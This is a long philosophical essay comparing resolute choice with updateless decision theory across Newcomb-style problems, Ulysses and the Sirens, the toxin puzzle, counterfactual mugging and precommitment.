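Hedden's account of options counts more directly against resolute choice than against Dai's theory. UDT 1.0 compares single outputs for the input it has received, so it never treats a sequence of acts as an option. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, but its defenders can describe this as a way of ranking the acts available now. Hedden needs a further premise to reject either version, namely that an agent should rank her decisions by her present probabilities. Most decision theorists accept that premise, but Dai rejects it.

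### DiGiovanni's case against updatelessness

Anthony DiGiovanni makes this premise explicit in an essay that uses Hedden's view against updateless theory. His main example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The earlier Maya has not seen the boxes, and the later Maya sees that both are full. They want the same things but have different evidence, so DiGiovanni treats them as two deciders.

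If earlier Maya can make later Maya leave the $1,000, she should do so. Later Maya then has nothing to decide, and nobody needs updateless theory to explain why she leaves the money. But if earlier Maya only forms an intention, later Maya is free to ignore it. DiGiovanni compares forming such an intention to endorsing a social norm, which does not oblige other people to follow it.

DiGiovanni answers the objection that people carry out intentions all the time. He says that in most cases, either nothing relevant changes between forming an intention and acting on it, or the intention itself settles the act. When people push their later selves to do something unwelcome, they also change how it will feel. For example, after working up the willpower to go to the gym, someone may find it easier to exercise than to go home. But he struggles to imagine preparing himself so well that he would feel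 worse about taking both boxes when they are open in front of him.

This is much the same as the objection that resolute plans are not feasible. It threatens any theory that relies on an earlier intention, but an updateless agent doesn't need one. Later Maya can look at the full boxes, work out which policy would have been best, and leave the $1,000 for that reason. DiGiovanni therefore also has to show that Maya's reasoning is bad.

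DiGiovanni considers an updateless theorist who says that later Maya is choosing a policy for problems of this kind, and that leaving the $1,000 is the policy that makes the most money. He replies that it makes the most money only from the standpoint of someone who does not know what is in the boxes, and later Maya does know. A theorist who judges her choice by the prior is assuming that she should not update, which is what the theorist was supposed to show.

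The updateless theorist can make the same complaint about DiGiovanni. He sees no independent reason to measure success from any perspective but the agent's own, which he takes to be her perspective after updating. Dai's algorithm has all of later Maya's information but evaluates its outputs by the prior. Saying that this is not its real perspective assumes that a rational agent must evaluate her options by her updated probabilities. Each side's argument therefore works only if one already accepts that side's standard of success.

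Their practical disagreement is smaller than this suggests. DiGiovanni agrees that someone who has not yet seen the boxes might reasonably convince herself that updatelessness is true. He sees no contradiction, because his view is a standard for judging decisions, and people can meet it without believing in it. But he worries that people will extend updatelessness to cases where no earlier self would have wanted to bind them. He also suspects that they overestimate what their intentions achieve. If Maya could always have changed her mind, she may give up the $1,000 without having had the benefits of a real commitment.

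The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued for paying in Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, the hitchhiker would gladly arrange for a bomb to blow off his arm if he failed to pay the driver in town. Carlsmith asks why he doesn't just skip the bomb and pay. DiGiovanni answers with a story about the hitchhiker's mother, who values his survival as much as he does. She meets her son and the driver in town, and the frail, harmless driver demands that she burn $5. Her son is already safe and nothing bad will happen if she refuses, so it would be strange to ask why she doesn't just burn the money.

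The mother's case lacks the feature that makes Carlsmith's question tempting, because the driver's decision to rescue her son did not depend on expecting her in particular to pay. If he had read her character in advance and made the rescue depend on it, an updateless theorist would say she should burn the $5. DiGiovanni would still say she has no reason to, but her refusal would be less obviously right.

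Someone can reject updatelessness without accepting causal decision theory. A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay described an agent who uses functional decision theory's supposition rule but evaluates her options only from her present standpoint. She takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she cannot see what is inside. She takes both boxes if she can see that they are full, and she refuses to pay Omega after tails because she no longer cares about the branch where the coin landed heads.

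### Planning and doing

Another argument for the present standpoint starts from the idea that what it is rational to plan and what it is rational to do must agree. The philosopher Brian Weatherson defends this for problems in which the agent has only one real choice. If it is rational to decide in advance to do X if she reaches a certain point, then X must be rational when she gets there. He argues that "What should I do if the coin lands tails?" and "The coin has landed tails, so what should I do?" are the same question.

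The staged Allais problem has only one real choice. Rhoda's rule favors the sure million in advance, but it favors the gamble if she applies it afresh once the choice comes up. Weatherson argues that his principle therefore rules out her attitude to risk, and he concludes that she must maximize expected utility.

But resolute Rhoda already satisfies the principle. She decides in advance to take the million, and when the time comes she still thinks taking it is rational. Updateless Maya satisfies it too, since she endorses paying Omega both before and after the toss. The principle requires the earlier and later judgments to match, but leaves open which must change if they conflict. It rules out Rhoda's risk function only when combined with separability.

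On its own, Weatherson's principle is more of a problem for some people who reject both theories. An evidential reasoner endorses the plan to pay Omega before the toss but refuses after tails, so her action does not match her plan. A causal reasoner who treats Omega's forecast as fixed avoids this problem, because refusing looks better to her both before and after the toss. With further assumptions, Weatherson uses the principle to argue for a form of causal decision theory.

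Someone with Rhoda's attitude to risk can also deny that the two questions are the same. In advance, she evaluates a whole gamble, including an 89% chance of a million from the other branch. Later, she evaluates only the part that remains. The two rankings compare different things, so they do not contradict each other. Weatherson notes that breaking his principle does not expose an agent to a sure loss.

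This reply defends Rhoda's rankings, but it does not by itself defend being resolute. If the two evaluations concern different things, McClennen still has to explain why her evaluation of the whole gamble should decide what she does when only part of it is left. He tried to do this with his pragmatic argument. The reply does not help Maya at the pub, because her evening involves no gamble.

### Schwarz on past and present beliefs

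Hedden's claim that no requirement of rationality links different times is controversial, even for belief. In his blog post *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz says that most philosophers seem to reject such requirements, though he has always found their view extremely implausible. He notes that if rationality only required people to fit their beliefs to their present sensory input, they would have to suspend most of their beliefs about their surroundings whenever they closed their eyes. Philosophers who hold the view must therefore mean something other than present sensory input by "evidence", and he complains that they rarely explain what.

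In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) imagines that you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and then take one out. You should believe that one apple is left, because you should keep the information about the first two apples and combine it with what you saw next. Hedden can say that you remember the two apples, so your present evidence already supports that belief. If you had forgotten them, he would not call you irrational. Schwarz disagrees because he thinks an ideally rational agent would not forget, though he allows that forgetting can be rational for people with limited memories.

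Schwarz also has a case in which memory does not help. On Monday, Maya knows that she is an ordinary person, and she starts building an exact duplicate of her brain in a vat. By Friday the duplicate is running, with the same experiences and apparent memories as hers. On some common assumptions about evidence, her evidence no longer favors being Maya over being the brain in the vat, so if only her present evidence counts, she should give each a probability of one-half. Schwarz thinks she should stay confident that she is not the brain in the vat, because she has learned nothing that she would have counted on Monday as a reason for doubt.

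Schwarz adds a bet in a variant where Maya duplicates her whole body and surroundings. On Monday, she pays $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if she ever went to school. Later, no longer sure that she had a childhood, she sells it back for $0.60 and loses $0.30. Hedden rejects arguments of this kind as question-begging, because they assume that a series of selves can do badly together only if something is irrational. Schwarz also argues that Maya's beliefs would foreseeably become less accurate, but admits he has little hope of persuading anyone firmly committed to the other side.

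Schwarz's most useful point for McClennen is that these requirements govern the process by which one state of mind turns into the next. Hedden asks why a person deciding what to believe now should give special weight to what she believed before. Schwarz answers that the requirements do not tell her to look up her old beliefs and adopt a revised version of them. Her old beliefs matter because the process starts from them. He asks us to imagine a creature made by joining one-second segments of different rational people in random order. Each segment could be perfectly coherent, but we would not recognize the result as an agent.

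A defender of resolute choice could say the same about plans. Rationality might govern how an intention develops into an act, so that Maya does not have to justify leaving the pub from scratch once there. This would also help with the teletransporter, since Schwarz thinks requirements on belief should follow the process of updating, whatever the truth about personal identity. But a requirement to keep one's information is easier to defend than a requirement to keep one's plans, because forgetting the apples makes Maya's beliefs less accurate, while abandoning her plan at the pub gets her what she now wants. Hedden has since allowed that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, provided they derive from requirements on what to think at a single time.

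Schwarz comes closer to updateless theory when he treats rational requirements as partial "construction manuals for ideal agents". In one of his cases, a treasure is in one of three chests. Someone opens the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday while Maya watches. If she sees the treasure, the same person puts her that night into the state she would have been in if the chest had been empty. By Wednesday, she will seem to remember two empty chests wherever the treasure is. Schwarz thinks she should then give each chest a probability of one-third, even if she really did see two empty chests, so nobody altered her memory.

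Maya's best response to what she saw therefore depends on what would have happened if she had seen something else, as it does for an agent who compares whole policies. But on Wednesday she does not know which of these things happened, so she is not giving weight to a possibility that she has ruled out. Schwarz's case for linking past and present beliefs does not require her to give weight to such possibilities, and he still recommends taking both boxes when she can see that both are full.

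## Changed tastes and predictors: where the verdicts part

Critics reject resolute choice and updateless theory for much the same reason, but the two theories do not always recommend the same act. McClennen, unlike Dai, allowed for agents whose tastes change after they make a plan. Dai's theory applies to predictors no matter when they made their forecasts, while a resolute agent's response to a predictor depends on when she planned and on her supposition rule.

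### Ulysses and the Sirens

In the *Odyssey*, Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore him if he begs for release. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the orders or the one who begs for release.

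These payoffs fit the story if the enchanted Ulysses dislikes the ropes as well as leaving.

| | Sail past untied | Sail past tied up | Join the Sirens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses before the song | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ulysses during the song | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Naive Ulysses approaches untied, joins the Sirens, and gets 0 by his earlier ranking. Sophisticated Ulysses uses the ropes and gets 8. Resolute Ulysses sails past untied and gets 10, provided he keeps his resolve while hearing the song. McClennen conceded that Ulysses should use the ropes if he would lose his resolve.

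A decision can make this difference only to a particular sort of person. *Rational self-commitment* makes this point using the modern Ulysses outside the bar. If he could pass by without trouble, he had no need to decide in advance, and if he expects to give in, a decision alone is unlikely to stop him. Resolute choice needs a Ulysses who would join the Sirens if he had no plan but can sail past because he has one.

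It also needs a reason to side with the earlier Ulysses. According to *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict* (2021), economists who study temptation tend to treat the desire at the moment of consumption as an impulse, not a real preference, and so they take Ulysses as their model of rationality. That is plausible for the Sirens' song, which is deadly, but the same payoffs could describe a student who takes a summer job in a village, plans to leave in the fall, and knows she will come to love the place. She could sign a contract now that would force her to leave. Few people would call her irrational if she didn't sign and then stayed.

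McClennen's test of mutual gain cannot distinguish the student from Ulysses, because it depends only on the payoffs. Spohn makes a similar argument about formal models of changing preferences in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*. For each of two such models, he describes two scenarios that fit the model but in which different strategies seem reasonable.

Updateless theory doesn't answer Pelc's question either. The definition in LessWrong's article *Updateless Decision Theory* contains one utility function, which Dai writes into the agent's code in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The song is another input, so it cannot change what the agent values. An updateless Ulysses with the payoffs in the top row sails past untied and gets 10, but only because his tastes never change. Advising a person whose tastes do change requires choosing a row, and the definition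 does not determine which.

Meacham offers a version of cohesive decision theory for each answer. One ranks strategies by the agent's initial utilities, so Ulysses sails past the Sirens. The other uses her current utilities, so he joins them once he hears them. Self-endorsement doesn't help us choose between these versions. Meacham describes someone who values only the happiness of sentient beings but expects to value only money later on. By her present values, she would like her later self to follow a different decision rule. Meacham does not count this against her current rule, because her complaint is about her future values.

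### A smaller reward sooner

In a less dramatic case of temptation, suppose Maya can have $60 in thirty days or $100 in thirty-one. She values any delayed reward half as much as an immediate one of the same size, a simple form of what economists call present bias. Today she values the two rewards at 30 and 50, so she plans to wait for the $100. On day 30 she will value them at 60 and 50, so she will want the $60.

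Resolute Maya waits anyway. Sophisticated Maya would pay her bank $20 to lock the money until day 31, because the remaining $80 is worth 40 to her today. An updateless agent waits if its utility function contains today's values, and takes the $60 if it contains day 30's values.

We could instead treat the two Mayas as separate updateless agents, each with her own utility function. The earlier Maya acts as a predictor, who locks the account if she expects the later Maya to take the $60. If the later Maya's policy is foreseen, then by her own values waiting is worth 50 and taking the $60 is worth only 40, because the earlier Maya will lock the account. So the later Maya waits, even though she finds the account unlocked and could have the $60 immediately. She does so as long as the earlier Maya's forecasts are right more than two-thirds of the time.

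Updatelessness thus gives the later Maya a reason that next week's Irene lacked when she wanted to abandon her diet. A similar idea appears in a LessWrong discussion of a creature whose values change every day. If Monday's creature can predict Tuesday's well enough, Tuesday's has a reason to return Monday's help. A commenter pointed out that this reason motivates Tuesday's creature only if it is updateless or does not know whether Monday's creature helped.

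If the bank offers no lock, the earlier Maya cannot respond to her forecast, and the later Maya takes the $60. In this example, two updateless selves keep to the plan exactly when both gain from it by McClennen's test. An agent who is simply resolute keeps to it in either case.

Expected regret may also be a reason to wait, and it requires neither a plan nor a prior. In *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a collection of essays for Gauthier, Finkelstein reads him as allowing people to resist temptation only if they already have a plan or a disposition to do so. She suggests that knowing one will regret giving in may be enough. If Maya gave in, she would probably wish on day 31 that she had waited for the $100. Expected regret is less useful to Ulysses, because giving in would kill him before he could regret it.

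### Values tied to the agent's position

People also value things differently depending on who and where they are. Suppose a machine copies Maya and puts one copy in each of two rooms. The copy in room 1 can take $10 for herself or give $30 to the copy in room 2. Before the copying, Maya cares equally about both and wants the copy in room 1 to give the $30. After she wakes up in room 1, she may prefer to take the $10.

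A utility function over complete histories cannot represent this change, because it ranks the two histories the same way whichever room she wakes up in. In the 2024 exchange about academic analogues of his theory, Dai said the theory "assumes away indexical values", which are values tied to the agent's own position. He had made the assumption implicitly and not entirely on purpose, and he did not see how to remove it while keeping the attractive properties of updatelessness. He was unsure whether such values are justified in people, but thought they were probably irrelevant or undesirable in AI systems.

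If Maya is resolute and planned before the copying to give the $30, she gives it even though she now wants the $10. An updateless agent who values both copies equally also gives it, but never wants the $10. Of the two theories, only McClennen's describes someone whose concern has narrowed.

Learning something can narrow an agent's concern in the same way. In the discussion of the changing creature, one contributor described an agent who cares about all the people she might become, in proportion to their probabilities. She then looks into a box and stops caring about the versions of herself who would have seen something else. On this description, ordinary updating can be a change of values, and much of what people call updatelessness is keeping one's values the same.

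The contributor also considered an agent whose values will turn into either A or B by chance. Such an agent should be willing to give something up for a suitable mixture of A and B instead, since her possible later selves could then make trades that benefit them all. Another participant thought such trades were a small part of the benefit, and argued that most of it comes from changing which later selves are likely to exist and from making some of them better off at the expense of others. McClennen's appeal to mutual gain does not apply when some of them lose.

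### When the plan comes before the prediction

Parfit's hitchhiker wants to live and to keep her money, and she wants both just as much in town as in the desert. If her life is worth $1,000,000 to her and the driver reads her correctly, a plan to pay him $1,000 is worth $999,000 and a plan not to pay is worth nothing. She makes her plan while he is judging her honesty, so it can influence him, and causal and evidential reasoners both plan to pay. A resolute hitchhiker then pays on arrival, and so does an updateless one. Paying is the better policy as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

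In town, the resolute hitchhiker pays because she planned to, and the updateless one pays because paying is the policy that gets people rescued. Some defenders of functional decision theory go further and deny that the hitchhiker gives up anything by paying. They argue that if the driver is infallible, nobody reaches town and then refuses to pay, so when she imagines refusing, she should imagine herself back in the desert. A critic can answer that she is already in town and that keeping her money won't put her back in the desert. Resolute choice doesn't require a view on this, so the resolute hitchhiker can agree that she would be $1,000 richer if she walked away.

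Newcomb's problem works the same way if Maya makes her plan before the prediction and the predictor can read it. Planning to take one box causes the predictor to expect that, so even a causal reasoner values that plan at $990,000 and a plan to take both boxes at $11,000. By the time she stands in front of the boxes, the prediction has been made, and if she reasons causally she would rather take both. She therefore needs resolve to carry out her plan, while an evidential reasoner still prefers to take one box. A sophisticated causal reasoner foresees that she would take both, and would pay up to $979,000 in advance to prevent it.

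Planning early helps the causal reasoner only if her plan affects the forecast. If the predictor relies entirely on Maya's childhood school records, a causal reasoner will plan to take both boxes, even if she plans before the predictor opens the file.

A standing plan to take one box whenever such a problem comes up is also harder to justify. Schwarz considers the argument that people should bind themselves to one-boxing because one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem and no worse elsewhere. He objects that being a one-boxer could make a difference in other problems too, and gives a counterexample he calls Newcomb's Revenge. Whether the standing plan is best depends on which predictors Maya expects to meet.

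### When the prediction comes first

Greene quotes the philosopher James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the timing is easier to see. On Monday, a rich psychologist stops Maya on her way to the bank and offers her $1,000. He tells her that on Friday he deposited $1,000,000 in her account if he predicted that she would refuse. Suppose she has never considered such an offer before, and he gives her an hour to think.

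If Maya supposes causally, she treats the deposit as unaffected by anything she plans now. Accepting is then worth $1,000 more than refusing, however likely it is that the million is in her account, so she plans to accept, and an hour later she does. If she supposes evidentially, she treats a plan to refuse as strong evidence that the million is there, so she plans to refuse and later does. She carries out her plan either way, so being resolute does not determine which plan she should make.

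An agent running Dai's algorithm refuses the $1,000 because the psychologist's forecast depends on what the algorithm outputs for this offer, even though he made the forecast on Friday. Her refusal depends on the supposition rule, not just on her being updateless. An agent following the causal version of Meacham's theory also judges whole strategies by her initial probabilities, but she takes both boxes if the forecast came before she was born.

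Resolve can still be useful after a prediction has been made. Meacham discusses a case, which he credits to Richter, about a man halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. Death has an appointment with the man in one of the two cities, and chose the city weeks ago using a highly reliable forecast of where the man would be. The man can reach either city in an hour, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside at nightfall, five hours from now.

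A causal reasoner starts toward Aleppo, becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, and turns back toward Damascus. Soon he thinks the same about Damascus and turns around again. He goes back and forth for four hours, and heads for the nearest city only when he has no time left. A resolute causal reasoner picks a city and keeps walking, which doesn't improve his chances of avoiding Death but saves him the four hours. An updateless agent who treats Death's forecast as depending on her policy considers the two cities equally bad, so she has no reason to turn around.

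### Open boxes

If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential reasoner also needs resolve to take only one, because she would rather take both once she sees that they are full.

What Maya plans therefore depends on when she plans. If she plans before the predictor studies her, and the predictor can read the plan, she plans to leave the $1,000 under either supposition rule. If she plans after the forecast but before looking, she plans to leave it if she supposes evidentially and to take it if she supposes causally. If she starts planning only after seeing two full boxes, she plans to take both. By contrast, an agent running Dai's algorithm leaves the $1,000 no matter when she hears of the problem.

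Maya's plan also has to cover what she will do if the other box is empty. In the version described earlier, the predictor considers only what she would do on seeing both boxes full, so she can take the $1,000 if the million is missing. Meacham's predictor leaves the box empty if either forecast would come true, as happens if Maya would take one box on seeing the million and both boxes otherwise. To get the million from this predictor, she must be willing to leave the $1,000 even if the other box is empty. If the predictor mistakenly leaves the box empty, a resolute Maya who planned early and an updateless Maya both get nothing.

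The philosopher Will MacAskill proposed a harsher case, known as Bomb. In one version, Maya has to take one of two boxes. The right box will cover her living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left box contains a live bomb, which she can see, and she will burn to death if she takes it. Omega puts a bomb in the left box if it predicts that she would take the right box on seeing the bomb. Otherwise it leaves that box empty. It gets such predictions wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

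A policy of taking the left box saves Maya the cleaning unless Omega makes a mistake. Judged in advance, it is her best policy unless she thinks burning to death is about a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. Updateless Maya therefore takes the box with the bomb. A resolute Maya who adopted the same policy before the forecast would take it too, but McClennen's appeal to mutual gain would not support her, because her later self burns to death, whereas a sophisticated chooser would be sweeping up glitter. In the transparent Newcomb problem, by contrast, her later self gets $1,000,000, while a sophisticated chooser would probably find only $1,000.

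Dai accepted that examples like this are a fair objection when they concern people, because people seem to have values tied to their own position. Maya cares about the person looking at the bomb, not about all the versions of herself who avoid some cleaning. An agent without such values may have no objection to the updateless verdict, but this doesn't help someone who has them.

### The toxin puzzle

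A reward can also depend on what someone intends rather than what she does. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. The contract forbids outside incentives, such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink, and tricks like hypnosis.

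Suppose a day of illness is as bad for Maya as losing $10,000. If she intends to drink the toxin and then drinks it, the result is worth $990,000 to her. If she intends to drink it and then pours it away, she gets the full $1 million, but she cannot plan to do this, because someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink.

Kavka doubts that she can form the intention. In his view, an intention must rest on reasons for the act, and tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. He compares intentions to beliefs, which people cannot adopt just because they want to. He allows that a promise to herself might help if she were one of the "strange people" who take pride in never breaking one.

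McClennen thought that a resolute chooser could simply intend to drink and then do it, whereas a sophisticated one would have to spend resources to bind herself. Gauthier also defended drinking, and *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (Levy 2009) sets out Gauthier's argument. Intending to drink and then drinking is better for Maya than doing neither, and she can follow that course only if she believes she will drink. On this view, if it was rational for her to intend to drink and everything has gone as she expected, it is rational for her to drink.

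Levy objects that the money made the intention rational, but drinking does nothing to obtain the money. It may be rational to intend something that it would be irrational to do. He also denies that Maya owes it to her past self to keep a promise, since that self already has what she wanted. Levy's objection resembles the one about Irene's diet, since the expectation that Maya would drink has already had its effect. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) also criticizes both Gauthier's and McClennen's answers.

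Dai's theory gives Maya a reason to drink if her intention at midnight depends on what her algorithm will output tomorrow. A policy of drinking is then worth $990,000, and a policy of pouring the toxin away is worth nothing. Kavka's story rules out statistical evidence that drinking goes with winning, because the recipient is either the first person to get the offer or finds that past winners drank less often than past losers. But Maya's intention may still depend on her own policy.

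Without that link, neither theory would require her to drink. If the scanner only checked whether she was gritting her teeth and muttering that she would drink, a resolute Maya and an updateless Maya would both do that, collect the million, and not drink the toxin.

### When the verdicts agree

Resolute and updateless agents act alike under the following conditions. The resolute agent must actually have made a plan, before any prediction that the plan could affect, and her values must not have changed since. The plan must have been the best policy by the updateless agent's prior and supposition rule. Both agents must break ties in the same way, as the case of Eve's apple showed.

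These conditions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, an evidential reasoner who plans after the forecast still takes one box, as an updateless agent does. But if we drop any one condition, we can find a case where the agents choose differently.

Resolute choice requires an earlier plan, whereas an updateless agent can work out a policy even if it never made a plan. If values change, a resolute Ulysses still sails past the Sirens without being tied to the mast, while an updateless agent with the later Ulysses's utilities joins them. To agree, the two agents must also rank gambles the same way, since resolute Rhoda takes her sure million where an updateless agent who maximized expected utility would gamble.

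To test the timing condition, suppose both agents reason causally about the psychologist's offer. Resolute Maya makes her plan on Monday, after the deposit, and accepts the $1,000. The updateless agent evaluates a strategy she would have been following since before Friday, and she refuses if following it would have affected what the psychologist saw in her. If both had reasoned evidentially, both would have refused, even though Maya made her plan after the deposit.

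Resolute choice and updateless decision theory can also disagree because they start from different priors. Meacham considers an agent whose initial probabilities already reflect what is in the boxes. If she reasons evidentially, she never expects to get rich by leaving the $1,000, so she takes both boxes even if she can bind herself in advance. A resolute evidential reasoner who planned while she was uncertain about the contents leaves the $1,000. Meacham notes that "initial probabilities" could mean the first ones the agent ever had, but he prefers those she ought to have with no evidence. People rarely plan from either, since they use what they have learned so far.

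Schwarz's Two Buttons case tests the supposition rule. Maya chooses whether to press a first button, and then whether to press a second. A predictor has already forecast both choices, and she is certain that the forecast is right. If the predictor forecast that she would press only the first button, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If it made any other forecast, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise.

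Schwarz's causal reasoner cannot settle on pressing only the first button, because if she expected to do that, she would expect $15 from pressing neither. She can settle only on pressing both, which gets her $10 if she is resolute. An agent running Dai's algorithm compares the policies' payoffs, taking into account that the forecast varies with the policy, so it presses only the first button and gets $12. If Schwarz's reasoner reconsidered after pressing the first button, pressing neither would no longer be an option, and she could also get $12, which is $2 more than she gets by being resolute.

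In the table below, the updateless agent uses Dai's supposition rule, so forecasts vary with the policy. In the predictor cases, early plans can affect the forecast.

| Case | Resolute agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ulysses | Sails past untied | Sails past with the earlier tastes; joins the Sirens with the later ones |
| $60 on day 30 or $100 on day 31 | Waits for the $100 | Waits with today's values; takes the $60 with those of day 30 |
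| Parfit's hitchhiker, plan made in the desert | Pays | Pays |
| Newcomb's problem, plan before prediction | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Newcomb's problem, prediction before plan | Takes both if causal, one if evidential | Takes one box |
| Transparent boxes, plan before prediction | Leaves the $1,000 | Leaves the $1,000 |
| Transparent boxes, plan after prediction but before looking | Takes both if causal, leaves the $1,000 if evidential | Leaves the $1,000 |
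| Toxin puzzle | Drinks | Drinks, if the intention depends on the policy |

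## Precommitment, and plans that nobody adopted

McClennen and the defenders of updateless theory share an argument. An agent who could bind herself cheaply in advance would do so, and therefore she should act as if she were bound. McClennen used it against sophisticated choosers who spend resources on binding devices, and Yudkowsky and Soares used it against causal reasoners who would do the same. Applied to counterfactual mugging, the argument runs as follows:

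1. Before the toss, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 to Maya, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.
2. If she expected to refuse after tails, she would therefore give almost $4,950 for a contract that forced her to pay.
3. The contract does nothing except make sure that she pays. If she would pay without one, she would get the same results and save the fee.
4. So if the coin lands tails and she has no contract, she should pay.

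The first three steps show that, before the toss, Maya is better off being someone who will pay than someone who needs a contract. But the conclusion is about what she should do after tails, when paying costs $100 and brings her nothing. That requires a further premise, that her judgment from before the toss still has authority.

For McClennen, that authority comes from a plan. A resolute chooser who heard about the game on Sunday, decided to pay, and learned on Monday that the coin had landed tails would pay because she had decided to. But in Nesov's story, Maya first hears of the game after the toss, so she made no plan. The argument is only about what she would have done if someone had offered her a contract.

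An agreement that Maya would have made, but didn't, does not usually bind her. If she would have bought travel insurance at the airport but nobody offered it, she doesn't owe anyone the premium after a smooth trip. An updateless theorist can point out, though, that without a policy the insurer would have paid her nothing if she had broken her leg. Omega would have paid her after heads without any contract, just because it foresaw that she would pay after tails.

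The lack of a plan also matters less in the ordinary Newcomb problem. A contributor to LessWrong argued that if the universe is deterministic, Maya was always going to choose as she does, so a good enough predictor can treat her as committed whether or not she thought about it beforehand. She also actually gets the million if she takes one box, whereas in the mugging she would benefit only if the coin had landed heads, and it landed tails.

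### Committing at the first opportunity

People who accept the first three steps but not the conclusion can take an intermediate position. Suppose that on January 1 Maya is an ordinary causal or evidential reasoner who realizes that she may face problems like Omega's. She can't list them all, so she makes a single general commitment. In every situation from then on, she will do what she would have wanted to commit to on January 1 if she had thought of that situation. LessWrong users call the resulting theory the "son" of the original, as in "Son of EDT" for evidential decision theory.

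In March, Omega tosses a coin, tells Maya that it landed tails, and asks her for $100. She has never heard of this game, but she pays because on January 1 she would have given the coin even odds and wanted to pay. She didn't need updateless theory to justify her commitment, since making it was the best choice by her probabilities at the time. In effect, she is a resolute chooser with one plan broad enough to cover problems she never imagined.

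Which muggings the commitment covers depends on what had already happened, and on what she already knew.

| Situation on January 1 | Maya began as a causal reasoner | Maya began as an evidential reasoner | Agent running Dai's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega has not yet tossed the coin or studied Maya | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Omega has tossed the coin and made its forecast, but Maya doesn't know the result | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
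| Maya knows that the coin landed tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

If Omega made its forecast in December, nothing Maya does in January can affect it, so causal Maya has no reason to commit to paying. Evidential Maya would treat her commitment as good evidence that Omega forecast it, and she would want to pay as long as she didn't know how the coin had landed. Once she knows it landed tails, committing to pay just means agreeing to lose $100. An agent running Dai's algorithm ignores these dates.

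This approach assumes that Maya can make a real commitment, not just form an intention of the kind DiGiovanni distrusts. An AI that can rewrite its own code may be better able to make such a commitment.

But if committing early is good, an AI should presumably do it as soon as it starts running, when it knows very little. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* defends Son of EDT as a conventional alternative to updatelessness, arguing that it would act about as sensibly as an updateless agent, except perhaps around the time of its creation. The post attributes the early danger more to the situation than to the theory, since it is unsafe to "hand a newborn agent a screwdriver" unless someone can undo the changes and restart it. Waiting would let the agent commit with better beliefs, but it would also know the results of more coins before it committed. Maya, for example,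 would not have paid in March if she had waited until April to commit.

### Reasons to go further

If Maya already knew on January 1 that the coin had landed tails, she needs a reason to pay that doesn't depend on her having committed.

Meacham's theory reconstructs Maya's initial probabilities after the fact, whether or not she ever had them. The coin is fair under those probabilities, no matter when she learned the result. But the precommitment argument started from an earlier Maya who would gladly have signed a contract, and in this case she may never have existed. DiGiovanni objects that people appeal to updatelessness even when there was no earlier self who would have wanted to bind the later one. He says that he himself, for example, was never in a position to wonder whether he would exist.

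*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gives an example in which someone builds an agent to plant flowers, examines its code, and runs it only after predicting that it will plant them. Planting is bad for the agent, but less bad than never existing. Planting is therefore the better policy if judged from a standpoint where the agent doesn't yet know whether it will exist. But by the time the agent can consider the question, it is already running, and it would keep running if it planted nothing. Resolute choice gives it no reason to plant, because it had no chance to make a plan before its builder decided to run it.

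A designer, by contrast, does exist before the agent observes anything. In 2024, Dai wrote that he was unsure whether people should pay Omega but more certain that we should build AIs that do.

Another possible reason to pay is that Maya cares about what happens in the heads branch. She may think that branch exists somewhere, or she may care about it even if it doesn't. She is then making an ordinary trade of $100 here for $10,000 that another Maya gets there. She should pay if a dollar there matters to her more than a hundredth as much as a dollar here. This reason doesn't require an earlier self or a plan, but it doesn't apply to someone who cares only about the branch she is in.

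Maya might also suspect that Omega is simulating her. Suppose Omega makes its forecasts by running a copy of her, with all her experiences, and telling the copy that the coin landed tails. After heads, the copy hears this, and after tails, the real Maya does. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

to the real Maya, which is exactly the value of paying as judged from before the toss. She would pay if she gave even 1% probability to being the copy. This lets her pay after updating, but only under conditions that Nesov's story doesn't guarantee. The copy has to care about the real Maya's money. Omega, who is supposed to be honest, has to tell the copy something false. And a predictor that relied on her diary instead of a simulation would give her no reason to think she might be a copy.

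A more radical approach is to reject updating. Its appeal comes largely from puzzles about anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists or occupies a certain position. One well-known rule for such reasoning supports the conclusion that humanity will probably die out fairly soon. Under its main rival, a philosopher can be nearly certain, without doing any experiments, that the universe contains an enormous number of observers. Some rules also lead agents to accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. An updateless agent avoids these problems because it never estimates how probable each world is given its own existence. A LessWrong contributor who compared the reasons for acting updatelessly thought that most of the case for it came from these anthropic puzzles.

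A commenter replied that nobody can avoid anthropic reasoning so easily. Anyone who assigns probabilities to possible worlds has to decide how likely she was to observe her own existence in each of them, and refusing to update on her existence has strange consequences too. Maya would also still need to choose a prior if she rejected updating, and her prior affects her decisions much more when she doesn't revise it.

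### Omega and a digit of pi

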